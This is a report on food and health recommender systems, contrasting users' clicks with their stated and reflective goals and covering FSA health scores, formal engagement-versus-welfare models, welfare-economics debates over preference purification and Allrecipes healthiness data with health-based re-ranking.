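# Serving People's Considered Goals or Their Clicks: Evidence from Food and Health Recommenders

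## Clicks, stated goals and considered preferences

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Food recommenders do this for recipes, groceries, restaurants and meal plans. Most of them learn from what people click, bookmark, buy and rate, which works less well when people eat differently from how they would like to eat.

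Suppose a user, Marta, signs up to a recipe app and ticks a box for less saturated fat. A few days later, she clicks on a cheesecake recipe. The app could then recommend more cheesecake, based on her click, or something leaner, based on the box she ticked. The choice depends on which one the app's designers assume is better evidence of what she wants, and the designers of most systems have chosen the click.

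### From clicks to a ranking

The app first records events, each consisting of a user, a recipe and a value. The value may be a star rating (explicit feedback) or a click or purchase (implicit feedback). An algorithm then estimates the value for every recipe Marta has not yet seen and shows her the few with the highest predicted values.

One family of algorithms bases its recommendations on the content of the food. *Food Recommender Systems Important Contributions, Challenges and Future Research Directions* (Trattner and Elsweiler, 2017) gives a simple example in which the system predicts that a user who liked recipes with tomatoes will like other recipes with tomatoes. Suppose Marta's click adds one point each to cream cheese, butter, sugar, eggs and biscuits, and the app scores a recipe by the average points of its ingredients. Another cheesecake with the same ingredients scores 1, a lemon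 tart of butter, sugar, eggs, flour and lemons scores 3/5, and a lentil soup scores 0.

Collaborative filtering ignores the ingredients and uses the behaviour of other users. The simplest form finds people whose ratings resemble Marta's and shows her what they liked. A common variant, matrix factorisation, gives every user *u* and every recipe *i* a short list of numbers, *p* and *q*, and predicts the value as the sum of their products, *p*(*u*,1)*q*(*i*,1) + *p*(*u*,2)*q*(*i*,2) + … The algorithm adjusts the numbers until these sums are as close as possible to the recorded values. If Marta clicks on cheesecake, and people who click on cheesecake also click on carbonara, the app will soon show her carbonara.

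A designer who records a click as a positive value assumes that choices reveal wants, though the arithmetic would also allow the click to count as a lapse. Testing relies on the same assumption. According to *Food Recommender Systems* (Elsweiler, Hauptmann and Trattner, 2022), researchers usually compare algorithms by how far predicted ratings are from real ones, or by whether items the user is likely to accept rank near the top. An algorithm that predicts Marta's next cheesecake does well on such a test whether or not she is glad she chose it.

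Clicks can mislead even when users have no inner conflict. In one study that Elsweiler and colleagues review, participants liked some recipes but turned them down because they lacked the time or equipment that day. Choices also depend partly on what a site displays. On the German recipe site Kochbar, which promotes only new uploads, bookmarks for a recipe drop off sharply after a short while because people stop seeing it.

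### Five answers to the same question

Five terms recur in this field. The table applies each to Marta and shows the dessert screen that would result on Wednesday night.

| Term | Meaning | Marta's case | Wednesday's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed choice | What a person clicks, buys, rates or eats, taken as a sign of what the person wants | She clicked on a cheesecake | More cheesecakes |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want when asked, whether or not they have thought about it | She ticked "less saturated fat" | Sorbet, with almost no saturated fat and plenty of sugar |
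| Ideal preference | What a person says, in a survey or experiment, that they would ideally want | Asked how she would ideally eat, she answers "no desserts" | No desserts |
| Reflective goal | An aim a person endorses after informed and unhurried thought | After seeing her doctor and thinking for a week, she settles on cheesecake with her sister on Sundays and yoghurt otherwise | Yoghurt |
| Health score | A number computed from a food's nutrients under a public guideline, whatever the user wants | None needed | The lowest-scoring dish, perhaps a bean salad she dislikes |

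All five screens differ, so any two of the ideas can lead to different recommendations, though on many evenings they will agree. Ideal preference and reflective goal are the easiest pair to confuse. Asked what she would ideally choose, Marta may give a stricter answer than she would live by, and she can give it in ten seconds without knowing anything about her cholesterol. Her reflective goal is the only item in the table that nobody can measure directly, though what she says after a week's thought is good evidence of it.

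A stated goal can be harmful. Suppose Marta had an eating disorder and entered a limit of 600 kilocalories a day. An app that followed this limit would injure her, and her click on the cheesecake might be closer to what she would endorse when well. More ordinarily, she may have ticked "less saturated fat" because a sign-up page about health goals seems to call for an answer and that one is respectable. In that case the click is the better guide, and an app that hides desserts is acting on a polite answer rather than on something she wants.

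In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Marta wants the cheesecake and may also want not to want it. Frankfurt's example, as summarised in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, is an addict who desires both to take the drug and not to take it, and who wants to act on the desire to abstain. A "wanton" addict has the same two desires but does not care which one prevails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains what Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built on this distinction: a decision deserves protection from interference when the person's higher-order desires endorse it. Critics replied that a hypnotist could implant the higher-order desire, that it might need the backing of a third-order desire and so begin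 an endless series, and that nothing makes the higher desire the "true self". Frankfurt later answered the second objection by saying that the series stops when a person commits without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. That answer helps in theory, but a designer who has only one tick and one click cannot tell whether Marta has made such a commitment, or whether a diet advertisement implanted her higher-order desire.

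### Computing a health score

The health score in the table depends only on nutrient figures, not on Marta's opinion. In the work this report follows, recipe researchers most often use the FSA score, named after the UK Food Standards Agency. It is based on the traffic-light colours on British food packets. The Department of Health's *Guide to creating a front of pack (FoP) nutrition label* (2016) sets the cut-offs for these colours. *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness* (Starke, Willemsen and Trattner, 2021) gives each of four nutrients 1 point for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red, then adds the points. The total runs from 4, the healthiest, to 12. The ready meal below is the guide's worked example, and the figures for Marta's cheesecake are invented.

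| Per 100 g | Green up to | Red above | Ready meal | Points | Cheesecake | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 3.0 g | 17.5 g | 2.2 g | 1 | 25 g | 3 |
| Saturated fat | 1.5 g | 5.0 g | 0.4 g | 1 | 14 g | 3 |
| Sugars | 5.0 g | 22.5 g | 1.5 g | 1 | 24 g | 3 |
| Salt | 0.3 g | 1.5 g | 0.35 g | 2 | 0.5 g | 2 |
| FSA score | | | | 5 | | 11 |

A portion over 100 g is also rated red for any nutrient that exceeds a fixed amount: 21 g of fat, 6 g of saturated fat, 27 g of sugars or 1.8 g of salt. The ready meal weighs 400 g and is under all four limits. A lasagne with 2 g of saturated fat per 100 g would be amber under the per-100 g limits, but a 400 g helping contains 8 g, which makes it red.

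The score is easy to compute but leaves a good deal out. A sorbet with 25 g of sugars per 100 g and hardly any fat or salt gets three greens and a red, a total of 6. *Color-Coded Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels*, a survey of packaged foods in the United States, classed anything below 7 as healthy, so the sorbet would pass. Energy gets no colour, so every meal in Marta's 600-kilocalorie day could score a perfect 4. People can still eat foods with high scores. The Department of Health tells shoppers that a red light is a reason to watch how often and how much they eat of something.

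Trattner, Elsweiler and Howard (2017), in *Estimating the Healthiness of Internet Recipes*, also score recipes from 0 to 7 by how many World Health Organization ranges they meet. Those ranges cover protein, carbohydrate and fibre as well. *Traffic-light front-of-pack environmental labelling across food categories* uses a different scale, also called the FSA score, which runs from −15 to +40 and credits foods for fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables. "FSA score" here always means the 4-to-12 version.

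### Ways of helping, and changes of mind

Suppose the designers decide to help Marta eat less saturated fat. The simplest method is post-filtering, in which the recommender first predicts what she will like and a further step re-ranks the results or removes some of them. Sorting by saturated fat in that step serves the preference she stated, whereas sorting by FSA score follows a public guideline and would place her sorbet below a dish with more saturated fat and less sugar.

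Re-ranking is a nudge, a change in how an app or shop presents options that shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing prices much. Giving the leaner recipe the better photograph is also a nudge. Deleting the cheesecake from the results is not, because Marta can no longer pick it. A boost is information or training that helps people carry out their own choices better. In an example from Elsweiler and colleagues, an app recommends a recipe because it contains lentils, which the user likes, and adds that lentils are a good source of iron and B vitamins. They argue that boosts are better because nudged people learn nothing and return to their old habits once the nudge is gone. That is plausible, but they also report that few studies have followed users for long. Boosts and nudges can also overlap, since a message that lists only the merits of lentils steers users while informing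 them. Elsweiler and colleagues accept that their example would equally fit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "educative nudge".

Choices can also depend on timing. A person makes an advance choice before the moment of eating and an immediate choice at that moment. Dynamic inconsistency means choosing differently in advance and on the spot from the same options. Marta shows it if she picks fruit on Sunday for Wednesday's dessert, then picks cheesecake from the same menu on Wednesday. But if her sister turns up with a cheesecake on Wednesday, the options have changed, and Marta may simply be responding to that. A person who expects to waver can use commitment, which means voluntarily giving up the option to change one's mind later. For example, Marta might ask the app on Sunday to lock the dessert pages until the weekend. Inconsistency alone shows that no single ranking can match both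 choices, but it does not establish that the Sunday choice was right.

### Criticism from within recommender research

Some people who build these systems objected to the reliance on behaviour. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) complained that their field had come to favour clicks over ratings and live tests of user activity over surveys, and to ignore what people say whenever it conflicts with what they do. They accepted that behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour well, but they worried about engagement, the measured use of a system through clicks, time spent, ratings and return visits. They cited a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix said the company could not tell from its key measure, people watching films, whether a viewer was getting value or was addicted. Later theorists made the same point using the example of a bowl of potato chips.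 Food sites have a similar problem, since their popular recipes tend to be unhealthy.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two explanations for why users say one thing and do another. Users may not understand their own desires, in which case the system does well to follow their behaviour rather than their words. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case every recommendation based on past clicks strengthens the habit. They name healthier eating as a case where past behaviour looks insufficient as a guide. They also suggest matching advice to a person's progress towards change: someone who has barely considered a change needs information, someone preparing for it needs a plan, and someone keeping it up should not see suggestions that might prompt a relapse.

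This is a position paper and reports no experiment. Its weak point is that it offers no test for telling the two possibilities apart, even though they call for opposite treatment of Marta. The obvious test is to ask her whether she was content with Wednesday's choice.

Asking people what they want also has problems. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) sets them out partly as a comic dialogue. Executives at an invented company, Gamaface, need one number for their software to maximise. Randy, a libertarian, proposes engagement, corrected by an occasional prompt that asks users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do. Harald, who studies users, prefers to minimise regret. He would have people look back over a timeline and rate how close each activity came to what their ideal self would do. Nichola,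 the ethicist, distrusts both proposals. She argues that people can regret a choice even when they would have regretted the alternative more. She would rather use the engagement and regret of similar users with more life experience, or a philosophy or religion that the user picks as a guide.

Under Randy's proposal, Marta gets the prompt about the cheesecake with the fork in her hand, and she might well answer 9. Under Harald's, she gets it on Thursday morning, when she might answer 3. Lyngs and colleagues note that what users say depends on when someone asks and on whether the question describes the same options as gains or as losses. Marta may say yes to "lower your risk of heart disease" and no to "give up butter", so whoever writes the question partly shapes the preference she states.

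That reply weakens the case for taking the box at face value, but it does not strengthen the case for relying on clicks, which depend just as much on ranking and photographs. The errors in people's behaviour are also not random. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A model that treats every departure from the best choice as noise may infer that this person prefers to smoke. They argue that equating true preference with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives, even if nobody can show which alternative is best. They would let users choose how a system infers their preferences.

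Some evidence supports giving people that sort of control. GroupLens' *Putting users in control of their recommendations* describes buttons on the film site MovieLens that let users ask for more popular or less popular titles. Users reported that the adjusted lists helped them more in finding something to watch. But a taste for obscure films is not a conflict between a person's goals and impulses. Marta could choose Harald's method on Sunday and switch to Randy's on Wednesday night, and a designer who stops her from switching has already decided that her Sunday choice counts for more.

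## Formal models of users whose choices conflict with their aims

Ekstrand and Willemsen warned that recommendations based on past clicks can strengthen a habit the user wants to break. Later researchers put the problem into equations, which makes it possible to work out when following clicks hurts people and by how much. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without this doubt.

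### A session with two decision-makers

Suppose Marta's recipe app adds a feed of short dessert videos, and she opens it after dinner. Kleinberg and colleagues split a user like her into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts to the video on the screen, while system 2 looks ahead and weighs what the session is worth. They use these names from psychology for vividness; the model needs only the split. Four numbers describe the session:

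- *v* is the average value to system 2 of a video she still wants to see.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that system 2 wants another.
- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to system 1. When it does, she watches the next one without asking herself whether to stop.

Marta watches one video, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on for as long as system 2 wants more. The expected number of wanted videos is therefore 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*), and each leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. After that she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her. But she can leave only when a video fails to catch system 1. She sits through at least one unwanted video with probability *p* and at least two with probability *p*², which gives an expected *p* + *p*² + … =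 *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of these costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It takes system 1 into account, so Marta stays away if the expected net utility is negative. The table varies only *p*. It fixes *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 1, which gives 5 wanted videos with a total net utility of 2.5.

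| *p* | Unwanted videos | Session length if she opens the app | Net utility | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Watches |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Watches |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 7.33 | 0.17 | Watches |
| 0.714 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | On the point of quitting |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 | Quits |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthens the session by 22 per cent and cuts Marta's net utility by 89 per cent. On the company's charts, sessions grow steadily until *p* reaches 5/7, about 0.714, and beyond that she stops using the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero.

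The designers in this model want only what is good for Marta. They can see how long she stays but not what she gets out of it, so they assume she stays because she is enjoying herself. If *p* were zero, they would be right, because she would stay longer only if system 2 wanted more. An A/B test, which compares two versions of the app on randomly chosen groups, would show an improvement at every step up to the point where she quits. An independent browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed by her past activity would have the same flaw, so removing the profit motive is not enough.

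The model is purely theoretical, and the only loss it counts for Marta is her time. If the videos lead her to bake and eat a cheesecake, the effect on her health counts only if someone includes it in *v*. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit, so tonight's session does not change *p* tomorrow.

### When engagement and welfare move together

Designers cannot set *p*, *q* and *v* directly. They choose features such as topic, length and editing style, and each choice produces some combination of the three values. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the content manifold. The shape of this manifold determines whether more engagement means more welfare.

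If the app hires better cooks, and both *v* and *q* rise while *p* stays at zero, sessions lengthen and Marta is better off. The table above shows the opposite case. A mixed case is probably more common, since a video that grabs attention is often more enjoyable too. Let *v* = 1.5 + 0.8*p*, with *q* and *W* as before. Marta's net utility then rises from 2.5 at *p* = 0 to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, even though she watches one video more than she wanted. Beyond that point it falls, reaching zero at about *p* = 0.86, where the session lasts almost 11 videos. A designer who keeps raising *p* to increase engagement therefore helps her at first but eventually leaves her worse off than at *p* = 0.

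Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it has a higher *p*, or if it has a higher *q* and a lower *v*. In the second case, the user needs longer to get what she came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. A recipe that opens with a long story about the cook's family has the same effect, and neither example involves a lapse of self-control.

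They also show that following engagement is nearly harmless when no content has a high *p* and all of it has roughly the same value. If *p* never exceeds *α*, and every *v* is within *β* of some common value *v*₀, then the user loses at most 2*β* times the length of the best session, plus *α*(*v*₀ + *β*)/(1 − *α*). With *α* and *β* both 0.05, *v*₀ = 1.5 and a best session of 5 videos, the user loses at most 0.58 out of a best possible utility of about 2.5. Most of the 0.58 comes from the small differences in value, because the user can lose a little on every video.

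Recipe sites more often show a page of thumbnails than a stream. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to this case by assuming that the user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of appealing to Marta's system 1, she chooses this way 49 per cent of the time from a page of three and 89 per cent of the time from a page of ten. A longer page also gives system 2 more options when no thumbnail appeals to system 1. In most of the cases they computed, the page length that maximises engagement was longer than the one that is best for the user, but they also constructed a case where it was shorter.

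### Data that could separate the cases

The designers cannot tell from session length whether *p* or *q* has gone up. As other evidence, they could ask Marta how satisfied she was with the session. Such surveys produce far less data than clicks do, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the company use them as a check and rely less on session length if changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction.

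Comparing long and short sessions on an unchanged app is riskier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that very long sessions are more satisfying than shorter ones whenever *q* exceeds *p*, since the user probably wanted a session that long. At *p* = 0.7 in the worked example, their formula gives an expected utility of 0.5 for a session of one video, about −0.2 for eight and 1.7 for twenty. An analyst who looked only at the longest sessions would conclude that the feed was doing well, though the average visitor gains almost nothing.

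Asking Marta how many videos she had wanted to watch is more direct. If she says 5 but averages 7.33 in the log, the gap of 2.33 implies a *p* of 2.33/3.33, or 0.7. The gap is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target, because a person who never opens the app has no gap, and because the best setting for Marta in the mixed case above included one unwanted video.

The company could also count visits. A user whose free time is worth 1.05 instead of 1 would still open the app at *p* = 0.5 but would have stopped by *p* = 0.7, so longer sessions among fewer people suggest that *p* is rising. The company could also observe how people respond to design changes. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay adds far more viewing of cakes than of soups, the cake videos probably have the higher *p*. That inference depends on the designer's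 guess about how autoplay affects people, which the company cannot confirm from its logs.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

Marta might also skip cheesecake videos so that the app stops offering them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In this model, system 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long she stays with it. The algorithm maximises viewing time and infers her user type from what she opens and skips.

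In an invented example, Marta watches a cheesecake video for 10 minutes and gets 8 units of value from it, while she watches a yoghurt video for 4 minutes and gets 10. If she opens every video, an algorithm that maximises watch time will show her cheesecake rather than yoghurt. For yoghurt to produce more watch time on average, she must open fewer than 4 in 10 cheesecake videos while still opening every yoghurt video. She loses 8 units of value with each cheesecake video she skips.

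How much she has to skip depends on the other users. If enough of them share her aims, the algorithm offers yoghurt from the start and she pays nothing. If most visitors are happy with cheesecake, she has to show that she is different. Skipping one video costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on every later recommendation. Shirali assumes that users discount each future step by a factor *γ*, so skipping pays only if *γ* is above 8/10. In terms of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), Marta must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. The general threshold, which Shirali calls the burden of alignment, is

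*r*(yoghurt) / (*r*(yoghurt) − *r*(cheesecake)),

where *r* is what each video is worth to her. If the cheesecake videos were worth 9, the threshold would double to 10, because each success would gain her less. If her horizon is below the threshold, she opens everything, the algorithm keeps showing her cheesecake, and her losses grow for as long as she uses the app. Steering therefore requires foresight, which is hard on people who want help precisely because they find it difficult to look ahead.

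A button that takes a little effort to click can lower the threshold. Suppose clicking "not for me" takes Marta 0.2 units of effort. She can then open nearly 40 per cent of the cheesecake videos and still make her type clear, because people who like what the algorithm shows them have no reason to click the button. In this example, the threshold drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. A button that took no effort would lower it a little further in Shirali's formula, but the formula assumes that the algorithm responds to the click. A company that maximises viewing time might prefer not to offer the button.

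The model generously assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Shirali cites earlier studies with evidence that people choose their clicks strategically, but the thresholds come from theory. Shirali also applies the model to a chatbot that charges by use, where a student may gain from a long conversation while an engineer only wants a quick answer.

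### Is the long-run self the true one?

In both models, system 2's preferences determine what is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the long-run set as the real one. That choice strongly affects the worked example, where the unwanted videos are worth nothing. If system 1's pleasure counted and each of those videos were worth 0.5, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower Marta's utility from 2 to 1.33, instead of from 1.5 to 0.17. If each were worth more than 1, the longer session would be better for her.

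In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give economists a way to compare options without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices to trust. They describe every choice by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that a planner does not count as part of the options. Examples include the time of choosing and the order of a menu. An option *x* is better than *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any condition. If the person chooses *x* under some conditions and *y* under others when both are available, the criterion does not rank them.

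Suppose Marta picks yoghurt on Sunday for Wednesday, picks cheesecake from the same menu when Wednesday comes, and never picks the bean salad when either of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks yoghurt and cheesecake above bean salad but doesn't rank them against each other. They prove that its rankings are never circular and that no other criterion ranks more pairs without overruling one of the person's choices. A designer who follows it would know to drop the bean salad, which the FSA score might have put first, but not whether to recommend yoghurt or cheesecake, which is the question Marta cares about.

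Bernheim and Rangel show that asking her which of her choices should count does not break the tie. She has to answer before Wednesday's dessert, so her answer is another choice made at a distance from the food and cannot settle whether distance improves judgement. Some people would say that she thinks more clearly on Sunday because the cheesecake is not in front of her, while others would say that she appreciates what she would be giving up only on Wednesday.

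Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make because they have misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car, which does not show that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if Marta bought the cheesecake because she misread its label, her purchase should not count. Bernheim and Rangel extend the argument to addiction, citing evidence from neuroscience that cues linked to a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. It is an empirical question whether a photograph of cheesecake has a similar effect. An ordinary liking for cake is not a misunderstanding, so it gives no reason to discard the choice.

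Hunger complicates the case further. Bernheim and Rangel treat it as part of what a person is choosing, so "cheesecake if I am hungry, yoghurt if I am not" would be a single option. If an app asks Marta on Sunday what she wants on Wednesday without mentioning hunger, it may record a conflict that would disappear if it asked what she wants when she is hungry and when she is not. One grocery experiment, described in a later section, measures welfare in three ways instead of choosing one.

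They do find a formal argument for the long-run view. Take a person who gives extra weight to the present but treats all later dates patiently. Suppose an analyst counts only the decisions this person makes once, with full commitment, and ignores those made step by step. For an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. If that moment is short, the plan is close to what a fully patient person would choose. But this result holds largely because nobody can choose their past consumption, so the analyst cannot learn from choices what the later selves would have wanted earlier on.

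### The objection to an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the idea that people have consistent preferences hidden beneath their errors. They call the attempt to recover these preferences "purification". They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no one has explained how this inner agent reasons.

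In their main example, Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, would help him get what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these and is otherwise exactly like Joe. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but logic does not determine how he should weigh one against the other. If weighing them does not settle the choice, he can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of reasoning. Joe's inconsistency therefore need not be an error, and he may have no hidden preference for the cafeteria to serve.

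They allow that people can make mistakes. A household that pays more than it has to for identical electricity has made a mistake, because price ranks the options independently of anyone's taste. Cake and fruit have no such ranking. A health score would rank them, but that ranking would not be Joe's own.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that system 2 has the complete and consistent preferences that models of divided users require. System 1 is older in evolutionary terms and can produce fairly successful behaviour by itself. System 2 may have developed to help with the hard cases, which is no reason to expect its preferences to be complete or consistent. This objection applies only partly to Kleinberg and colleagues, who disclaim the psychology but still have to assume a user who knows when she has had enough. Infante and colleagues allow that a model of two systems may be reasonable for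 someone who keeps trying and failing to quit a drug.

Choosing in advance does not avoid the problem either, because advance choices can still depend on the time of day they are made. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for the following week. The workers picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

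### Replies

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes the claim that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. In the argument as his critics quote it, a man named Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require assuming that a perfect reasoner lives inside him.

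Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by describing Joe in more detail. He values his health and his looks, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets eating the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. Both regrets are sincere, and both depend on where he is. Asking him which setting shows his true self would not help, because his answer may also change with the setting.

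The reply works against anyone who takes a single expression of regret as proof. That includes Harald, the fictional researcher in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue, who would minimise regret. The reply is weaker against a lasting pattern. If Joe regrets the cake at breakfast, at work and on the train, but never regrets the fruit for more than a few minutes, context explains little of the difference. A designer could check this by asking people about their regrets at several times of day, covering both the desserts they ate and those they turned down.

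*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues instead that purification needs only structural rationality, not an inner rational agent. Structural rationality is usually understood as coherence among a person's attitudes. However, Joe could become coherent by giving up the cake or by giving up the regret, and coherence alone does not favour either. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. It distinguishes approaches that infer the preferences that should count by requiring them not to vary with context from approaches that rely on consumer sovereignty.

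Bernheim and Rangel are less exposed to this objection because they do not look for hidden preferences. They hold that choices deserve respect whatever lies behind them. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that their framework survives Sugden's criticism once economists rethink the foundations of anti-paternalist welfare measurement, so there is too little reason to adopt Sugden's more radical alternative. The objection does apply to their step of discarding suspect choices if someone discards Wednesday's choice of cheesecake merely because it was tempting, but not if they discard it because of a misread label.

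Sugden's alternative, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Sugden later defended it by arguing that opportunity comes before welfare and particular ingredients of well-being, such as health. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers the criticisms and points to limitations in the alternative. One limitation for a recommender is that opportunity is a good reason to keep both the cheesecake and the yoghurt within Marta's reach, and to let her lock the dessert pages if she wants to, but it doesn't determine which one the app should put at the top of the screen.

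## What recipe-site records and offline tests show

Most recipe apps use past behaviour to choose which recipe to put at the top of the screen. In *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes*, Trattner and Elsweiler (2017) measured how healthy the results are. In July 2015 they collected 60,983 recipes, 17 million bookmarks and about a million ratings and comments from Allrecipes.com, which claimed to be the world's largest food-focused social network. The site estimated nutrient figures for 58,263 of the recipes by matching their ingredients to a nutrition database.

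### Few recipes met the guidelines

Trattner and Elsweiler gave each recipe an FSA score and counted how many of seven World Health Organization ranges it met. Only 79 recipes (0.14 per cent) met all seven, and two thirds met just one or two. But the WHO wrote those ranges for a whole day's food, so a dish that misses some is not necessarily a bad choice. On the FSA score, 4 per cent of recipes were green for all four nutrients and 1 per cent were red for all four. The average score was 8.13, and about a quarter of recipes scored below 7, the level counted as healthy in the American survey of packaged foods.

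Desserts had the worst average FSA score of the site's 27 categories, at 9.64, and the category called "Healthy" had the best, at 5.6. Drinks had the second best, at 6.01, but 32 people who rated the categories from 1 (unhealthy) to 7 (healthy) gave drinks only 2.9. They may have been thinking of sugar, whereas drinks do well on the FSA score because they have almost no fat or salt.

### Popular recipes were somewhat less healthy

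Trattner and Elsweiler compared healthiness with users' reactions for the 1,963 recipes that had at least 100 ratings and comments. Recipes with higher ratings tended to have worse FSA scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with FSA scores was 0.10 for the warmth of the comments and 0.06 for the number of ratings. Only the warmth of the comments correlated significantly with the WHO score, at −0.05. A recipe's category predicted its healthiness far better than any of these reactions did.

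The evidence on bookmarks is mixed. According to the study's summary, people bookmark the least healthy recipes most often, but bookmarks are not among the significant correlations it reports. In its regression, which controls for ratings and the number of ratings, recipes with more bookmarks actually have better FSA scores. Perhaps people bookmark recipes they intend to cook and rate those they have eaten, which would make a bookmark more like an advance choice. But popular recipes collect more of both bookmarks and ratings, so a regression cannot reliably separate the two counts.

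The cut-off of 100 ratings also hides the fact that popular recipes are less healthy on average than the rest. The study's distributions imply an average FSA score of about 8.5 for the 1,963 popular recipes, against 8.13 for the whole collection, and only 17 per cent of the popular recipes score below 7. Among the popular recipes, though, popularity is only weakly related to health. *Eating Healthier* (2020) likewise calls ratings a poor guide to healthiness, because many highly rated online recipes are unhealthy.

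### Algorithms did worse than their users

Trattner and Elsweiler then hid some of the ratings of 4,791 active users and used nine methods to recommend five recipes to each user. They measured accuracy by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when recipes with hidden ratings appear nearer the top of the list. The table shows six of the methods, before and after the researchers re-ranked the results by health.

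| Method | Accuracy before | FSA before | Accuracy after | FSA after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (finds groups of recipes that the same people rate) | 0.0395 | 9.11 | 0.0321 | 7.32 | 19% |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.0365 | 9.11 | 0.0303 | 7.36 | 17% |
| BPR (learns which of two recipes a user prefers) | 0.0325 | 9.25 | 0.0205 | 6.72 | 37% |
| Most popular recipes for everyone | 0.0294 | 9.00 | 0.0228 | 7.33 | 22% |
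| Recipes similar to those the user rated | 0.0178 | 8.65 | 0.0109 | 6.12 | 39% |
| Random | 0.0029 | 8.49 | 0.0022 | 4.31 | 24% |

The recipes users had rated averaged about 8.6, barely worse than a random draw. Every method except random selection recommended less healthy recipes than these. LDA's recommendations averaged about 0.6 points worse than random, and users' own choices account for only about 0.1 points of that difference. Trattner and Elsweiler attribute the rest to algorithms promoting popular and highly rated recipes.

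Half a point on a scale from 4 to 12 is a small shift. But the list was less healthy than what people had chosen, so even a designer who completely trusts revealed choice has a reason to adjust it. The designer can bring the list back to the user's own average without having an opinion about what the user should eat.

### Multiplying by a health score

The re-ranking in the table is a form of post-filtering. Trattner and Elsweiler multiplied each predicted score by 13 minus the recipe's FSA score, so a recipe with the best FSA score had its prediction multiplied by 9 and one with the worst by 1. All the lists became healthier but less accurate, and the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the algorithm. LDA was still more accurate after the re-ranking than the most-popular list was before it, so a site that showed everyone the same favourites could have improved both health and accuracy by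 switching to re-ranked LDA.

They describe the procedure as parameter-free, and nobody has to set a parameter, but the multiplication still fixes how much higher a recipe's predicted score must be to offset a worse FSA score. A recipe with an FSA score of 11 needs three times the predicted score of a recipe with a 7 to rank above it, and nothing in the users' behaviour suggested that ratio.

The recipe collection also limited what re-ranking could do. Only the random list came close to a perfect 4. Its predictions carried no information, so the health multiplier determined nearly all of its order.

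### Adding health with a weight

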